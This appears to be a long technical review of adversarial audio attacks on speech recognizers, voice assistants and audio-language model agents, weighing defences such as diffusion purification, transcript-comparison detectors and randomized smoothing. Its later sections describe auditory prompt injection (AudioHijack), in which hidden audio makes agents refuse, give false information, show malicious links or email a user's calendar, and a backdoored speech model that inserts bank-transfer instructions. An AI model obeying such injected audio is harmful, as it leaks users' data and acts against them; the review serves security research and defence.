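Here a is slightly below 1 and falls with each step of added noise. The model then runs the same number of steps in reverse to reconstruct an estimate of the underlying speech. AudioPure uses three of the model's 200 steps, which under the model's usual schedule adds noise with a typical size of about 0.024 of full scale. This is much larger than the perturbation in the main test, which could change a sample by at most 0.002.

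Wu and colleagues tested AudioPure on a network that classifies single spoken digits. An informed attack cut the undefended network's accuracy from 100% to 1%. AudioPure kept accuracy at 84% under the attack, but lowered it from 100% to 97% on ordinary recordings. Low-pass and band-pass filters, smoothing and downsampling left accuracy at 0% or 1% under the same attack.

The 84% may be too high. An informed attacker has to send the gradient back through every cleaning step, which takes a lot of memory. Wu and colleagues saved memory with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation numerically. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) examined this method on DiffPure, the image cleaner that inspired AudioPure. Under attack with adjoint gradients, 74% of the images still got the right label, but only 47% did when the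 attack sent the gradient directly through a shortened version of the cleaning process. *DiffAttack* (2023), also on images, saves memory by handling the process in segments.

*De-AntiFake* (2025), by contrast, found that protective noise struggled to survive cleaning by diffusion models, even when it was designed with full knowledge of the cleaner. Speakers add this noise to their recordings to prevent voice cloning, and cloners use the diffusion models to remove it. But these tests used adjoint gradients and BPDA, the approximation described earlier for Dompteur's mask, and Lee and Kim found both weaker than direct gradients.

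Cleaning damages whole sentences more than single digits. Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, cleaned 900 attacked sentences before passing them to DeepSpeech. Two steps of noise reduced the attack's success from between 71% and 94%, depending on sentence length, to zero. On ordinary recordings, the share of correct characters fell from between 78% and 86% to between 65% and 67%. As in the MP3 test, cleaning removed the hidden command but did not restore the original text, with only 40% to 46% of its characters correct. The attacker did not account for the cleaner.

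Cleaning only suspicious recordings would reduce the damage to ordinary ones. Kayhan and Yan (2026) do this in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, for systems that detect faked voices. They clean each recording lightly and measure how much the detector's score changes. If it changes a lot, they clean the recording more strongly. They report that the defence has almost no effect on ordinary recordings and still works against an attacker who knows about it. A speech recognizer produces text instead of a single score, so applying this method to one would require a measure of how much two transcripts differ.

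### Comparing transcripts and measuring doubt

Kühne and colleagues also built a detector that transcribes each recording before and after cleaning and raises an alarm if the character error rate between the two transcripts exceeds 57%. It caught 94% to 98% of the attacked recordings, but it also flagged 19% to 24% of the ordinary ones, which is too many for a practical voice assistant. The attack was again not designed to evade the detector.

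Yang and colleagues' detector transcribes the first half of a recording by itself and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. The two nearly match for an ordinary recording. One attacked recording was transcribed in full as "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", but its first half alone was transcribed as "he goes cancer". The detector reached an AUC of 0.93, meaning it rated a randomly chosen attacked recording as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one 93% of the time. It only compares transcripts, so it does not make them less accurate, but it raises false alarms.

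Yang and colleagues also tried several attacks designed for the detector, most of which failed. One, built for cuts at a half, two thirds and three quarters of the recording, lowered the AUC to 0.785 when the detector cut at a random point. They still concluded that the method withstands informed attackers.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) overturned this conclusion. The informed attacks had failed even with no limit on the noise, which raised suspicion. An attacker with no limit should always succeed, if only by drowning out the original, so the fault had to lie in the attack. The corrected attack lowers two losses together, one that pulls the full transcript towards the target text and one that pulls the transcript of the first part towards the beginning of that text. The first part is cut at a quarter, a half and three quarters of the recording. The corrected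 attack produced the target text and fooled the detector every time. The median peak of the perturbation rose from 41 to 46 units on the 16-bit scale, an increase of about 1 dB.

Another detector runs several recognizers and raises an alarm when their transcripts differ too much. It assumes that adversarial examples fail on recognizers they were not made for, but Eisenhofer and colleagues point out that image attacks had already broken this assumption. The evidence for speech is mixed. Wong and Shen's snippets for one Whisper model never worked on another, while about half of Fang and colleagues' examples worked on systems they were not made for. An attacker who knows all the recognizers could also attack them together by adding up their losses.

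*Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification* (Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues, 2020) uses the uncertainty of a hybrid recognizer for digit sequences to detect attacks. In each frame, the recognizer's network assigns probabilities to 95 states. The entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p · log p, measures the network's uncertainty. It is 0 if one state gets all the probability and 0.69 if two states share it equally. The detector takes the highest entropy in the recording and flags values that would be unusual for ordinary speech. It needs no adversarial examples for training, and its AUC was about 0.99.

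The team also replaced the network with types designed to express uncertainty. Against these, the attacker got only 40% to 70% of the target words right, far fewer than against the standard network. One of these networks, which switches off random neurons and averages 100 runs, lowered accuracy on ordinary speech from 99.1% to 97.3%, tripling the errors. Averaging five separately trained networks slightly improved accuracy, to 99.4%, but requires running all five.

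The attack did not optimise for low entropy. An attacker who knew about the detector could add a penalty for high entropy, and the usual loss already favours confident predictions of the target states. Eisenhofer and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the detector, doubt that it would work against such attackers.

### A guarantee from random noise

Randomized smoothing is the only approach here with a proof of robustness. The system makes many copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the answer that most copies produce. An adversarial perturbation shifts the distribution of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new distributions mostly overlap, so the share of copies that produce any given answer can change only by a limited amount.

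Suppose answer A gets a share p_A of the copies and the runner-up gets p_B. No perturbation shorter than

R = (σ/2) · (z(p_A) − z(p_B))

can change the winner. The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared samples, and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share p of the values lie. If A gets 90% and the other answers 10%, the z values are 1.28 and −1.28. With σ = 0.5, R is then 0.64. A perturbation of length 0.5, which is one standard deviation, lowers z for A to 0.28 at worst, and A still wins with 61%. The guarantee covers every attack within the radius, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

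Smoothing greatly reduces accuracy. Wu and colleagues tried plain smoothing on spoken digits with σ = 0.5, using a network trained on noisy recordings. It guaranteed the right answer for 33% of recordings at a radius of 0.5 and only 49% at a radius of zero, although accuracy on this task is nearly perfect without smoothing. Removing the noise from each copy with a diffusion model gave 35% at a radius of 0.5 and 45% at zero. A perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over one second of sound changes each of the 16,000 samples by about 0.004 of full scale, while the protecting noise is more than 100 times as strong.

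Sentences are harder still, because copies that differ in one word no longer vote for the same answer.

### Smoothing shaped to human hearing

*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (September 2026) describes PALS, a method that protects an agent similar to Moshi, an open speech-to-speech model. In this agent, a codec converts the user's voice into a stream of codes, and a language model answers in speech. PALS trains the agent with noise shaped to match the attack. It adds the masking-shaped noise described earlier to the training recordings, and it also adds noise to the codec's internal features, with more noise in the directions in which those features normally vary. The deployed agent runs without added noise.

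The attacker knows the model and the defence, and must keep the perturbation at or below the masking threshold at every time and frequency. The aim is to force a chosen reply (a hijack), to silence the agent or to make it comply with a harmful request. The following results are for perturbations that reach the threshold:

| Defence | Hijacks that succeeded | Computed speech quality | WER on ordinary speech |
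|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 3.91 | 7.4% |
| Noise-removal network | 53.7% | 3.84 | 7.9% |
| Training with plain random noise | 41.5% | 3.78 | 8.3% |
| Smoothing of the input | 28.9% | 3.62 | 9.8% |
| Training on adversarial examples | 19.4% | 3.70 | 8.9% |
| PALS | 8.3% | 3.82 | 7.7% |

PALS also cut the success rate of silencing attacks from 88.4% to 11.2% and the rate of compliance with harmful requests from 76.2% to 9.1%. In normal use, speech quality fell by only 2.3%. Training takes about 1.4 times as long as usual, compared with 3.4 times for training on adversarial examples.

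These figures are not guaranteed. Only a second version of PALS provides a guarantee, by adding noise during use and taking a vote over 1,000 runs for each decision. Even if all 1,000 runs agree, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.993, which limits the radius to 0.616 at the chosen noise level. At a radius of 0.5, 47% of decisions are guaranteed. The radius is a distance between internal features, and converting it to a sound level requires an estimate of the codec's sensitivity. By that estimate, the guarantee covers perturbations about 26 dB below the masking threshold, a twentieth of the permitted amplitude. The weakest attack tested was 20 dB below the threshold, so the guarantee covers none of the tested attacks. It also applies only to which of nine types of reply the system gives, not to the wording.

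The 8.3% figure therefore depends on the strength of the attack, which ran for 1,000 rounds with five restarts but had to approximate the gradient through the codec's rounding step. The tests also kept the noise within the masking threshold. The Bochum attack on Kaldi had to exceed that limit to work well, so an attacker who accepts some audible noise might do much better against PALS too. Raising the limit until the attack succeeded would have shown how much noise it takes to defeat the defence.

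### Why the attacker has to know the defence

Playing Carlini and Wagner's adversarial examples through a loudspeaker made all of them fail, but a loudspeaker is not a defence. MP3 compression, light cleaning and rounding also disturb the recording, so they can stop existing examples without making new attacks any harder. In Yang and colleagues' results, rounding let through 4% of the existing adversarial commands and 98% of the new ones.

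*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* accepts tests against an attacker unaware of the defence only as a check that the defence works at all. By that standard, the results for the MP3 test, the diffusion cleaner for sentences and the entropy detector are weak evidence of security. An attacker can adapt without inside information, because it is easy to guess that a service compresses its audio and to test that guess.

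A test with an informed attacker can also mislead, because a failed attack may only mean that the attack was poor. One image defence from the same study averages a model's answers over mixtures of the input and other images. It had kept 63% accuracy against an unaware attack and about 57% against its designers' informed one. The small gap was suspicious, because knowing the defence should help an attacker a lot. A new attack that sent the gradient through the mixing step cut accuracy to 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% of the same model without the defence.

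## From a laboratory recognizer to commercial voice assistants

The 2018 paper gives two reasons for linking Kaldi to Alexa. Its introduction, citing other sources, lists Amazon's Echo among the commercial products that use Kaldi. Schönherr and colleagues also partly reverse engineered the firmware of an Amazon Echo, and write that their results "indicate" that the device uses Kaldi to process sound. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's German press release, *Geheime Botschaften für Alexa und Co* (2018), qualifies the claim with "vermutlich" ("presumably"). A year later the university described Kaldi without any hedge as integrated in Alexa and many other assistants, and said that tests on commercially available assistants were still to come.

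Even if the finding is right, it establishes little about Alexa's vulnerability. Kaldi is a toolkit, and a company that uses it trains its own network on its own recordings, so a public Kaldi model doesn't give an attacker the gradients of Amazon's network. An Echo also detects its wake word on the device but normally sends what follows to Amazon's servers, so the code in the firmware may not be what transcribes commands. Schönherr and colleagues note that makers of commercial recognizers don't publish their configuration. An attacker would first have to extract or imitate the model, a step their paper doesn't cover.

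In *Devil's Whisper*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2020) describe a July 2019 test in which they played hidden commands to four commercial assistants, including an Echo. The commands had been made for a public Kaldi model with Yuan and colleagues' *CommanderSong* method. In 80 attempts, no device carried out a command, though a device sometimes recognized a fragment such as "Hey Google" and woke up.

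The 2018 Echo firmware is also a poor guide to current products. In October 2026 the Japanese news site K-tai Watch (2026) reported the Japanese launch of Alexa+, an assistant built on generative AI, and Amazon (2026) announced five new home devices that run the latest Alexa. It is unclear which recognizers Alexa+, Siri and Google's assistant now use, and whether any of them still contains Kaldi. Some recent research does not test products, including that of Xie and colleagues, who published an attack on live speech in June 2026 and tested it only offline on public models.

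### What an attack on a product has to get past

An attacker who feeds audio files directly to Kaldi needs only a copy of its network. Attacking a commercial product requires the product's own network or a good substitute. The recording must also contain the wake word, unless the device is already awake, and it must still work when played through a loudspeaker in a room. Even the examples in *Imperio*, which were designed for such playback, rarely produced an exact command.

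The device then processes the sound before recognition. According to Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, it usually amplifies the signal, filters out noise, discards stretches without speech, and often changes the sampling rate. Each step can remove part of a perturbation. Finally, the attacker needs a harmful command that the assistant will carry out without asking for confirmation.

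Published tests often leave out one of these obstacles. *Devil's Whisper* hid the wake word along with the command for Google, Amazon and Microsoft devices, but tested Siri on phones that were already listening. The commands in ALIF, a 2024 attack described below, include "unlock the door" and "transfer the payment" but no wake word.

### Do hidden commands carry over to another recognizer?

An attacker without access to the product's network can make an adversarial example on a different recognizer and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the product. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) tested this in the survey *SoK*, under conditions that should have favoured the attacker. They trained copies of DeepSpeech that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting values. They used two standard attacks to make about 257,000 adversarial examples from 98 recordings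 that every copy transcribed correctly. None produced its target text on another copy.

They repeated the test with copies that also shared the random seed, and again no examples transferred. Graphics processors don't perform their calculations in the same order each time, so two training runs with identical settings produce slightly different networks. If an example fails even on a network trained with the same settings as its target, finding Kaldi inside an Echo helps an attacker very little.

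Some examples transferred when the target text was almost the same as the original transcript. Abdullah and colleagues used the recognizer's second-choice transcript as the target, which might turn "Mary had a little lamb" into "Mary belittled a lamb". Quiet examples then transferred 6.5% of the time and noisier ones 40%. With the third choice as the target, the rates fell to 3% and 31%.

A network's decision boundary separates inputs that give one transcript from those that give another. A quiet adversarial example typically lies just across this boundary, so it may fail on another network, where the boundary is slightly different. A noisier example can lie further past the boundary, which leaves a margin for the difference. Abdullah and colleagues therefore considered psychoacoustic attacks, which use a hearing model to keep the changes inaudible, less likely to transfer to other networks,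 but they did not test one.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues dispute the general conclusion in their 2021 survey. They transferred adversarial examples from DeepSpeech to Microsoft's commercial recognizer, and they attribute earlier failures to target phrases with weak acoustic features, not to anything inherent in speech recognition. The two positions are compatible if an attacker can strengthen the command's acoustic features, but this usually adds noise.

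Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, give the strongest evidence that transfer is possible. They optimized each example on several open recognizers of different designs so that it would not depend on the quirks of one. They report a 100% success rate on four online services, 16 open recognizers and two commercial voice-controlled devices, without querying any of these systems while making the examples. The average SNR was 21.9 dB for the online services and 15.8 dB for the devices, where the perturbation had about one thirty-eighth of the carrier's power. The optimization starts from a quiet recording of the spoken command, so a listener might pick out the command more easily than in the Bochum perturbations, in which nobody recognized any speech.

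*Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks that exploit the signal processing before the neural network, rather than the network itself. They distort a spoken command in ways that barely change the features the recognizer computes. Nearly all recognizers compute similar features, so these attacks transfer well. The researchers report that the attacks need fewer than 15 queries and a few seconds. But the distorted command sounds like a burst of noise, as did the commands that Carlini, Mishra and colleagues made in 2016, and it is not hidden in a harmless recording.

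### Devil's Whisper

*Devil's Whisper* hid commands in songs. For each company, the researchers sent about 1,500 queries to its public speech-to-text service and used the answers to train a small model that imitated it. They then made examples that worked on both the imitation and a stronger public Kaldi model. The paper reports success for 49 of 50 commands (98%). Ten of the commands were for IBM, which had no device to attack, so the team recorded the playback and sent the recording to IBM's online service.

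The 98% is the share of commands with at least one working example. An example counted as working if the device carried out the command at least twice in up to 30 plays. For 38 of the 50 commands, the device did so in more than a third of the plays. Most commands were fairly reliable, but an owner might hear the same odd clip several times before the device acted on it.

The paper also compares the attack with simpler ones, using two commands on each of four devices and ten plays of each recording. The loudspeaker stood 5 to 15 centimetres from the device:

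| Recording | Device carried out the command | Listeners who caught over half the command at first hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain synthetic speech | 80 of 80 | – |
| *CommanderSong* example | 0 of 80 | – |
| Song mixed with plain speech, fairly loud | 42 of 80 | 42.9% |
| Song mixed with plain speech, as quiet as the hidden command | 9 of 80 | – |
| *Devil’s Whisper* example | 46 of 80 | 0% |

Optimization outperformed mixing speech into the song. At nearly the same SNR, the mixed speech worked only 9 times, all with one command. When its success rate was similar to that of the optimized audio, many listeners could understand it.

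However, the hidden commands were plainly audible as noise. The team did not use a hearing model, and it kept the five songs out of ten that covered the commands best. The average SNR ranged from 7.9 to 12.1 dB across devices, so the perturbation had between a sixth and a sixteenth of the music's power. In a survey with 70 usable responses, 66.4% of answers described noise in the song, 16.1% described somebody talking, and 17.5% called the song normal. Nobody caught most of a command on first hearing, and 1.4% did on the second. According to the project page for *Devil's Whisper*, the commands become easier to understand once listeners know what they are, so an owner who suspects an attack might hear more than these participants did.

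Distance was a further limit, although one command reached an Echo from 2 metres and another reached Microsoft's Cortana from 50 centimetres.

Apple offered no public transcription service to imitate, so the team tested Siri with examples made for other assistants. Several worked in January 2019 but had stopped working by July. The researchers then played Siri eight songs mixed with plain spoken commands, and Siri recognized the command in only one. They suspect that Apple had updated Siri to ignore speech over music, which would have blocked the attack even if Apple had never examined it.

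### ALIF

*ALIF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) aimed to make attacks that need fewer queries and survive such updates. It distorts speech inside a speech synthesizer, between the stage that processes the text and the stage that produces the sound. A person should hear stuttering nonsense, while a recognizer still transcribes the words. Because the method uses no carrier or masking model, it belongs with the garbled commands of 2016 rather than with psychoacoustic hiding.

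With the best settings, ALIF produced working files for 46 of 48 combinations of command and cloud service, using about 35 queries each. Three months later, 74% to 100% of a larger set of files still worked, depending on the service.

The attacks worked less well when played through the air. Cheng and colleagues played recordings 15 centimetres from the device and counted a command as successful if it worked at least once in ten plays. Their best results were 8 of 10 commands on an Amazon Echo Dot and 7 of 12 on Cortana. The Echo result came from the best of 14 settings, which had an average success rate of about 51%. In a meeting room, with the loudspeaker 2 metres away, the Echo responded to 3 of 21 combinations of command and loudspeaker.

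They also tested downsampling, which lowers the sampling rate and so removes high frequencies, and then fed the files to the cloud services again:

| Treatment | Files that still worked |
|---|---|
| Sampling rate lowered to 12,000 per second | 17 of 44 (38.6%) |
| Sampling rate lowered to 8,000 per second | 9 of 44 (20.5%) |
| Frequencies below 500 Hz removed | 6 of 44 (13.6%) |

Cheng and colleagues take the first two results as a sign of robustness, because an earlier black-box attack failed completely at 12,000 samples per second, but they concede that downsampling is an effective defence overall. These conclusions may not hold for an attacker who expects downsampling, since Yang and colleagues' informed attack on DeepSpeech usually succeeded even when the sampling rate was halved. *Devil's Whisper* examples for IBM's service failed completely at 5,200 samples per second, while ordinary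 commands still worked, but its researchers also expect that an attacker who knew the rate could adapt.

It is unclear whether people can understand ALIF's recordings. Twenty volunteers transcribed 32 of them with an average WER of 80%, but the five native English speakers among them had a WER of 55%, so they understood many of the words. The conference reviewers wrote in their published summary that several of them found the samples "easily intelligible" and that the listening study was insufficient.

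### How dangerous is this for an owner?

The attacks are a concern because researchers have made real devices carry out commands that most listeners could not understand. In a 2018 press release from Ruhr-Universität Bochum, Thorsten Holz, one of the Bochum researchers, gave two reasons not to worry yet: the attack did not work through the air, and people used assistants only for convenience. *Devil's Whisper* weakened the first reason within about a year, although with a different and noisier attack. The second depends on what an owner connects to the assistant, and by 2021 Chen, Zhang and colleagues listed door locks and online purchases among assistants' uses.

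Plain speech worked in all 80 attempts in the *Devil's Whisper* comparison, takes seconds to produce and doesn't stop working when the recognizer changes. The real incident that Schönherr and colleagues mention also involved plain speech, when Amazon devices reacted to a purchase command in a television advertisement. By contrast, the successes of *Devil's Whisper*, ALIF and the zero-query attack all come from researchers' own tests.

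Hiding the command matters only when someone is close enough to hear it. The *Devil's Whisper* paper suggests the example of a driver who listens to the radio while a phone gives directions. An attacker who controlled the broadcast could hide "navigate to my home" in a song. But the phone would probably announce the new route, and assistants commonly confirm aloud what they have done, so the driver could still notice the attack.

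Commands shaped by a masking threshold are better understood as a laboratory result than as a practical threat to commercial voice assistants. The successes described so far come from recognizers whose internals the attacker could access, such as Kaldi, Lingvo and DeepSpeech, and mostly from audio files that were never played in a room. Noisier attacks do work on commercial products, but mainly when the attacker's loudspeaker is almost beside the device. Someone who can put a loudspeaker there, or take control of one already there, can often wait until the room is empty and use plain speech. A broadcast doesn't need such access, but the sound usually has to travel further than in most of these tests.

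The tests are also getting old. *Devil's Whisper* was tested in 2019 and ALIF around 2022, and Microsoft has since withdrawn Cortana. The results don't show that current assistants are safe, because newer recognizers may be easier or harder to fool. Cheng and colleagues found Amazon's service, which coped best with ordinary noise, easier to attack than Google's, which coped worst. They suggest that a more robust recognizer may be more likely to detect words in garbled sound, though they compared only a handful of services.

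### Safeguards that don't depend on the recognizer

Requiring confirmation for sensitive actions protects against both hidden and plain commands. A spoken "yes" is weak protection because an attacker can include it in the recording. A code that only the owner knows, or a tap on a phone, is much stronger because a recording can't supply it. Confirmation makes an assistant less convenient, especially for people who rely on voice control because they can't easily see or use a screen. It therefore makes sense to ask for confirmation before unlocking a door or sending money, but not before switching on a lamp.

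Owners can also limit the damage a successful attack can do, for instance by not connecting locks and alarms to the assistant or by setting a low spending limit. They don't need to know how the attack works to take these precautions.

Speaker recognition, which checks whose voice gave the command, should stop most television advertisements from triggering an assistant. It is less certain to stop a deliberate attack. Abdullah and colleagues point out that speaker recognition systems share their early stages with speech recognizers, and that the same kinds of attack often work on both. An attacker could also use a recording or a cloned voice of the owner. Speaker recognition is therefore a useful addition to confirmation but a poor substitute for it.

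Liveness detection checks whether a sound comes from a person or a loudspeaker. It suits this problem because every attack through the air described here needs a loudspeaker or an ultrasonic transmitter. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (2025) proposes such a check for smart speakers, based on their several microphones. Abdullah and colleagues reviewed earlier systems and were mostly sceptical. Several relied on machine learning that an attacker could also fool, one had a range of only 6 centimetres, and some needed extra sensors that manufacturers with thin profit margins would be reluctant to add. They considered one system promising, which worked at 5 metres and held up against an attacker who knew about it. *Devil's Whisper* warns that an attacker might evade such detectors by playing the sound from further away, but its own results suggest that distance would also weaken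 the attack.

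## Hidden audio instructions to AI agents

Older voice assistants match a transcript to one of a limited set of commands, so a hidden command can only trigger one of those. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser, a calendar or an email account, and it chooses which to use based on the request. People also give agents recordings to process, such as a meeting to summarize or music to identify. Someone who can alter one of these recordings may be able to steer the agent, even though the user never meant the recording to contain instructions.

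### Chains and audio-language models

The simpler way to let a language model process speech is to have a speech recognizer transcribe the recording and a text-only language model read the transcript. All the attacks on recognizers apply here. If an altered recording makes the recognizer output a sentence of the attacker's choosing, the language model can't distinguish it from words that somebody spoke. But the transcript is text, so the system can show it to the user, log it or scan it.

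An audio-language model processes sound directly and does not need a transcript. Its encoder turns the recording into features. Some models round these features to the nearest entries in a fixed codebook, producing audio tokens that the language model processes much as it does words. Others use a small network to convert the features to the language model's internal format, and at least one model does both.

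*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* describes the risk for agents that also answer in speech. Their microphone is always open, and they turn sound into spoken actions "without an inspectable transcript". An attacker can plant something early in a conversation and exploit it later. When played over the air, attacks confined to the masking threshold hijacked the undefended agent in 46.3% of trials, about half the rate for audio sent straight into the model.

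In normal use, audio-language models and chains may differ less than expected. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compares audio-language models with chains built around the same language model. Ultravox, an open model, behaved almost exactly like its matching chain, as if it transcribed the speech internally. Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently from its chain, and chains did better in background noise. When only the words matter, a developer may therefore lose little by using a chain, and gains a transcript that people can check.

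Passing a speech recognizer's transcripts to a separate agent does not by itself make the system safe. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes a test in which researchers altered speech models to add a bank-transfer instruction to the transcript whenever a particular person spoke. Four ordinary agents received the transcripts in a test environment, and all four made harmful transfers. This attack alters the model instead of the recording, but it shows how readily agents act on instructions inserted into a transcript.

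### Instructions inside the data

Prompt injection is an attack that puts instructions in material a language model is only supposed to process, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them. It works because instructions and data reach the model in the same stream. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if the model has credentials or tools, the attack can leak data or make unauthorized changes as well as produce a wrong answer.

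In auditory prompt injection, a third party alters a recording, a user asks an agent to process it, and the agent treats the alteration as an instruction. For example, an agent asked to summarize an altered podcast might email the user's calendar to a stranger.

Attacking an AI agent with hidden audio is in one respect harder than attacking a speech recognizer. The Bochum attackers controlled everything that Kaldi received, while an agent's reply also depends on the user's request, which the attacker can't see. The user may also be listening to the audio.

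### How AudioHijack works

The main study is *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, which Chen, Wang and colleagues posted in April 2026 and presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May. They know of only one earlier study of the problem, a 2023 proof of concept on two models, and people could hear its alterations to the audio.

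The AudioHijack attack assumes that the attacker has the complete model or a closely related one. The attacker can alter the recording but can't see or change what the user types or says. This situation can arise when a user uploads a tampered video or voice note, when a participant in an online meeting plays altered audio, or when an agent fetches media from web pages and messages by itself.

Chen and colleagues used gradient descent to craft audio that makes the model begin its reply with words the attacker chose. If the reply opens by agreeing to send an email, the model will probably go on to send it. They decided against mixing in a spoken command because people can easily hear it and it works only on models that follow spoken instructions.

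Parts of the method also appear in attacks on speech recognizers. Rounding features to audio tokens blocks the gradient, so the team used a smooth approximation, as in BPDA. Because an attacker may not know what the user will ask, they averaged over many sample requests, much as attacks through loudspeakers average over many rooms. They also favoured alterations that increased the model's attention weights on the recording. In a test on one model, Voxtral Mini, audio made for a single request succeeded in only 18% to 65% of trials with other requests, depending on the goal and on whether the attack steered attention. Audio made for many requests succeeded in more than 77%.

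### Success on 13 open models

The team tested 13 open audio-language models on requests that had not been used to make the audio. They first tested five kinds of misbehaviour that need no tools: claiming to hear nothing, refusing the request, giving false information, showing a malicious link, and taking on a different persona. Across 13,000 trials, the average success rate ranged from 84% to 94%, depending on the kind of misbehaviour. Three other language models judged whether each reply counted as a success.

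SpeechGPT was the exception, at 15% to 42%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its vocabulary of only 1,000 audio tokens, compared with more than 16,300 for the other two models that rely on tokens alone. With so few tokens, many small changes to a recording probably leave its tokens unchanged, which makes the attack harder. The explanation is plausible, but the models differ in other ways too, and nobody varied the vocabulary size alone. As a defence, such a small vocabulary would also probably discard detail that the model needs to understand speech.

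Three of the models could use tools, and the team gave them web search, file download, a calendar and email. The table shows how often the models carried out the planted action correctly. Where there are two figures, they are for two ways of writing the planted reply.

| Planted action | Ultravox | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | 99% and 100% | 92% and 91% | 96% and 91% |
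| Download a file | 100% and 86% | 83% and 78% | 95% and 89% |
| Read the calendar, then email it | 95% | 83% | 59% |

Reports of the study, including CyberInsider's *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds*, give its main result as an average success rate of 79% to 96% on 13 models. Both figures match averages from the tool tests, which cover only three models. The 79% is for the calendar and email task, and the 96% is for one version of the web search. The results for all 13 models fall within that range, so the reports aren't misleading about the size of the effect, but the evidence for unauthorized actions comes from fewer models than they suggest.

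Voxtral Mini's 59% partly reflects how often it asked the user for confirmation before sending the email, which stopped the planted action.

When Chen and colleagues altered only a short stretch of a recording, the attack's success rate fell from 97% in a one-minute clip to 58% in a ten-minute clip, though altering a longer stretch recovered most of the loss. They tested this only on the smallest model, with the easy goal of making it output that it heard nothing. An hour-long meeting may well be harder to attack, but they lacked the computing power to test one.

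### Commercial models from Microsoft and Mistral

Chen and colleagues then sent their altered recordings to three commercial services, one on Microsoft's Azure platform and two from the French company Mistral AI:

| Misbehaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Azure) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
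| Gives false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Shows a malicious link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Takes on another persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

These rates are high for attacks on commercial products, but the team sent only audio that had already worked on its own copies. For the Azure service and Voxtral Mini, those copies were open versions of the same models, so the attack hardly had to transfer. Voxtral Small is a better test of transfer because it combines the same audio encoder with a different and much larger language model. The success rate there was lower but far from zero, which suggests that products built on a shared open encoder may share its weaknesses. This is consistent with Abdullah and colleagues' failure to transfer any of their examples between copies of DeepSpeech, because those copies had separately trained weights.

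Chen and colleagues call the services "production-grade agents", but they reached them through programming interfaces and supplied the same tool definitions as in their own tests. The tests involved no customer's mailbox, and the team acknowledges that it did not examine complete platforms or devices. It also did not play the recordings through a loudspeaker.

The researchers disclosed the weaknesses to Microsoft and Mistral and sent them examples. According to AI Nexus Daily's *Voice AI Systems Are Vulnerable to Hidden Audio Attacks* (2026), a copy of an IEEE Spectrum article, Microsoft replied that the study tested the model directly, and that developers who build applications on it can add protection with the company's tools and guidance. Microsoft mentioned no safeguard specific to audio in its statement. Mistral did not reply to the magazine in time for publication.

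In the same article, lead author Meng Chen says that closed models such as those from OpenAI and Anthropic are much harder to attack but often contain open components, which the team is now studying. Chen also says that newer, unpublished work injects the audio into live voice chats. Eugene Bagdasarian of the University of Massachusetts Amherst expects compression and other processing to weaken such attacks in practice.

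### Reverberation instead of masking

AudioHijack passes the recording, piece by piece, through short filters that resemble a room impulse response, so the changes sound like room echo. It does not use a masking threshold. Chen and colleagues write that they left out psychoacoustic hiding because simple filtering easily removes it, and they cite Dompteur as evidence. This overstates Dompteur's result, since an informed attacker always got past the defense when its filter deleted only inaudible sound.

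A filter that deletes sound below the masking threshold should let through much of the change AudioHijack makes to a recording, because reverberation strengthens or weakens the loud components that the filter keeps. A larger filter margin would remove some of the change along with audible speech, but nobody seems to have tried this against AudioHijack. Training a model on noise shaped by the masking threshold may also help little, since it prepares the model for attacks that stay near that threshold.

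Reverberation also undermines Dompteur's reliance on listeners to notice an attack, because people hear reverberation in almost every indoor recording. Travers and colleagues would call such an attack plausible.

Whether listeners would in fact notice is unknown, because the study included no listening test. Its evidence is a set of computed measures, of which the signal-to-noise ratio is the easiest to interpret:

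| How the attack changes the recording | Speech | Other sounds | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise with a penalty on its energy | 22.2 dB | 25.3 dB | 27.2 dB |
| Reverberation | 29.3 dB | 28.6 dB | 30.1 dB |

For the reverberation rows, Chen and colleagues compared the attacked recording with a naturally reverberated copy instead of the original, a comparison they considered fairer. It shows that the attacked recording is close to ordinary reverberation, but it doesn't measure the change made by the reverberation itself. "Imperceptible" in the paper's title and "inaudible" in CyberInsider's therefore go beyond the evidence. Someone who knew the original could probably hear the difference.

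### Warnings and detectors

Chen and colleagues tried several defences on the model itself. Warning the model about injected audio, with examples, lowered the attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most kinds of misbehaviour. Asking the model to check whether its reply matched the user's request caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of ordinary recordings. This check nearly always missed false refusals and claims to hear nothing, because such replies look harmless.

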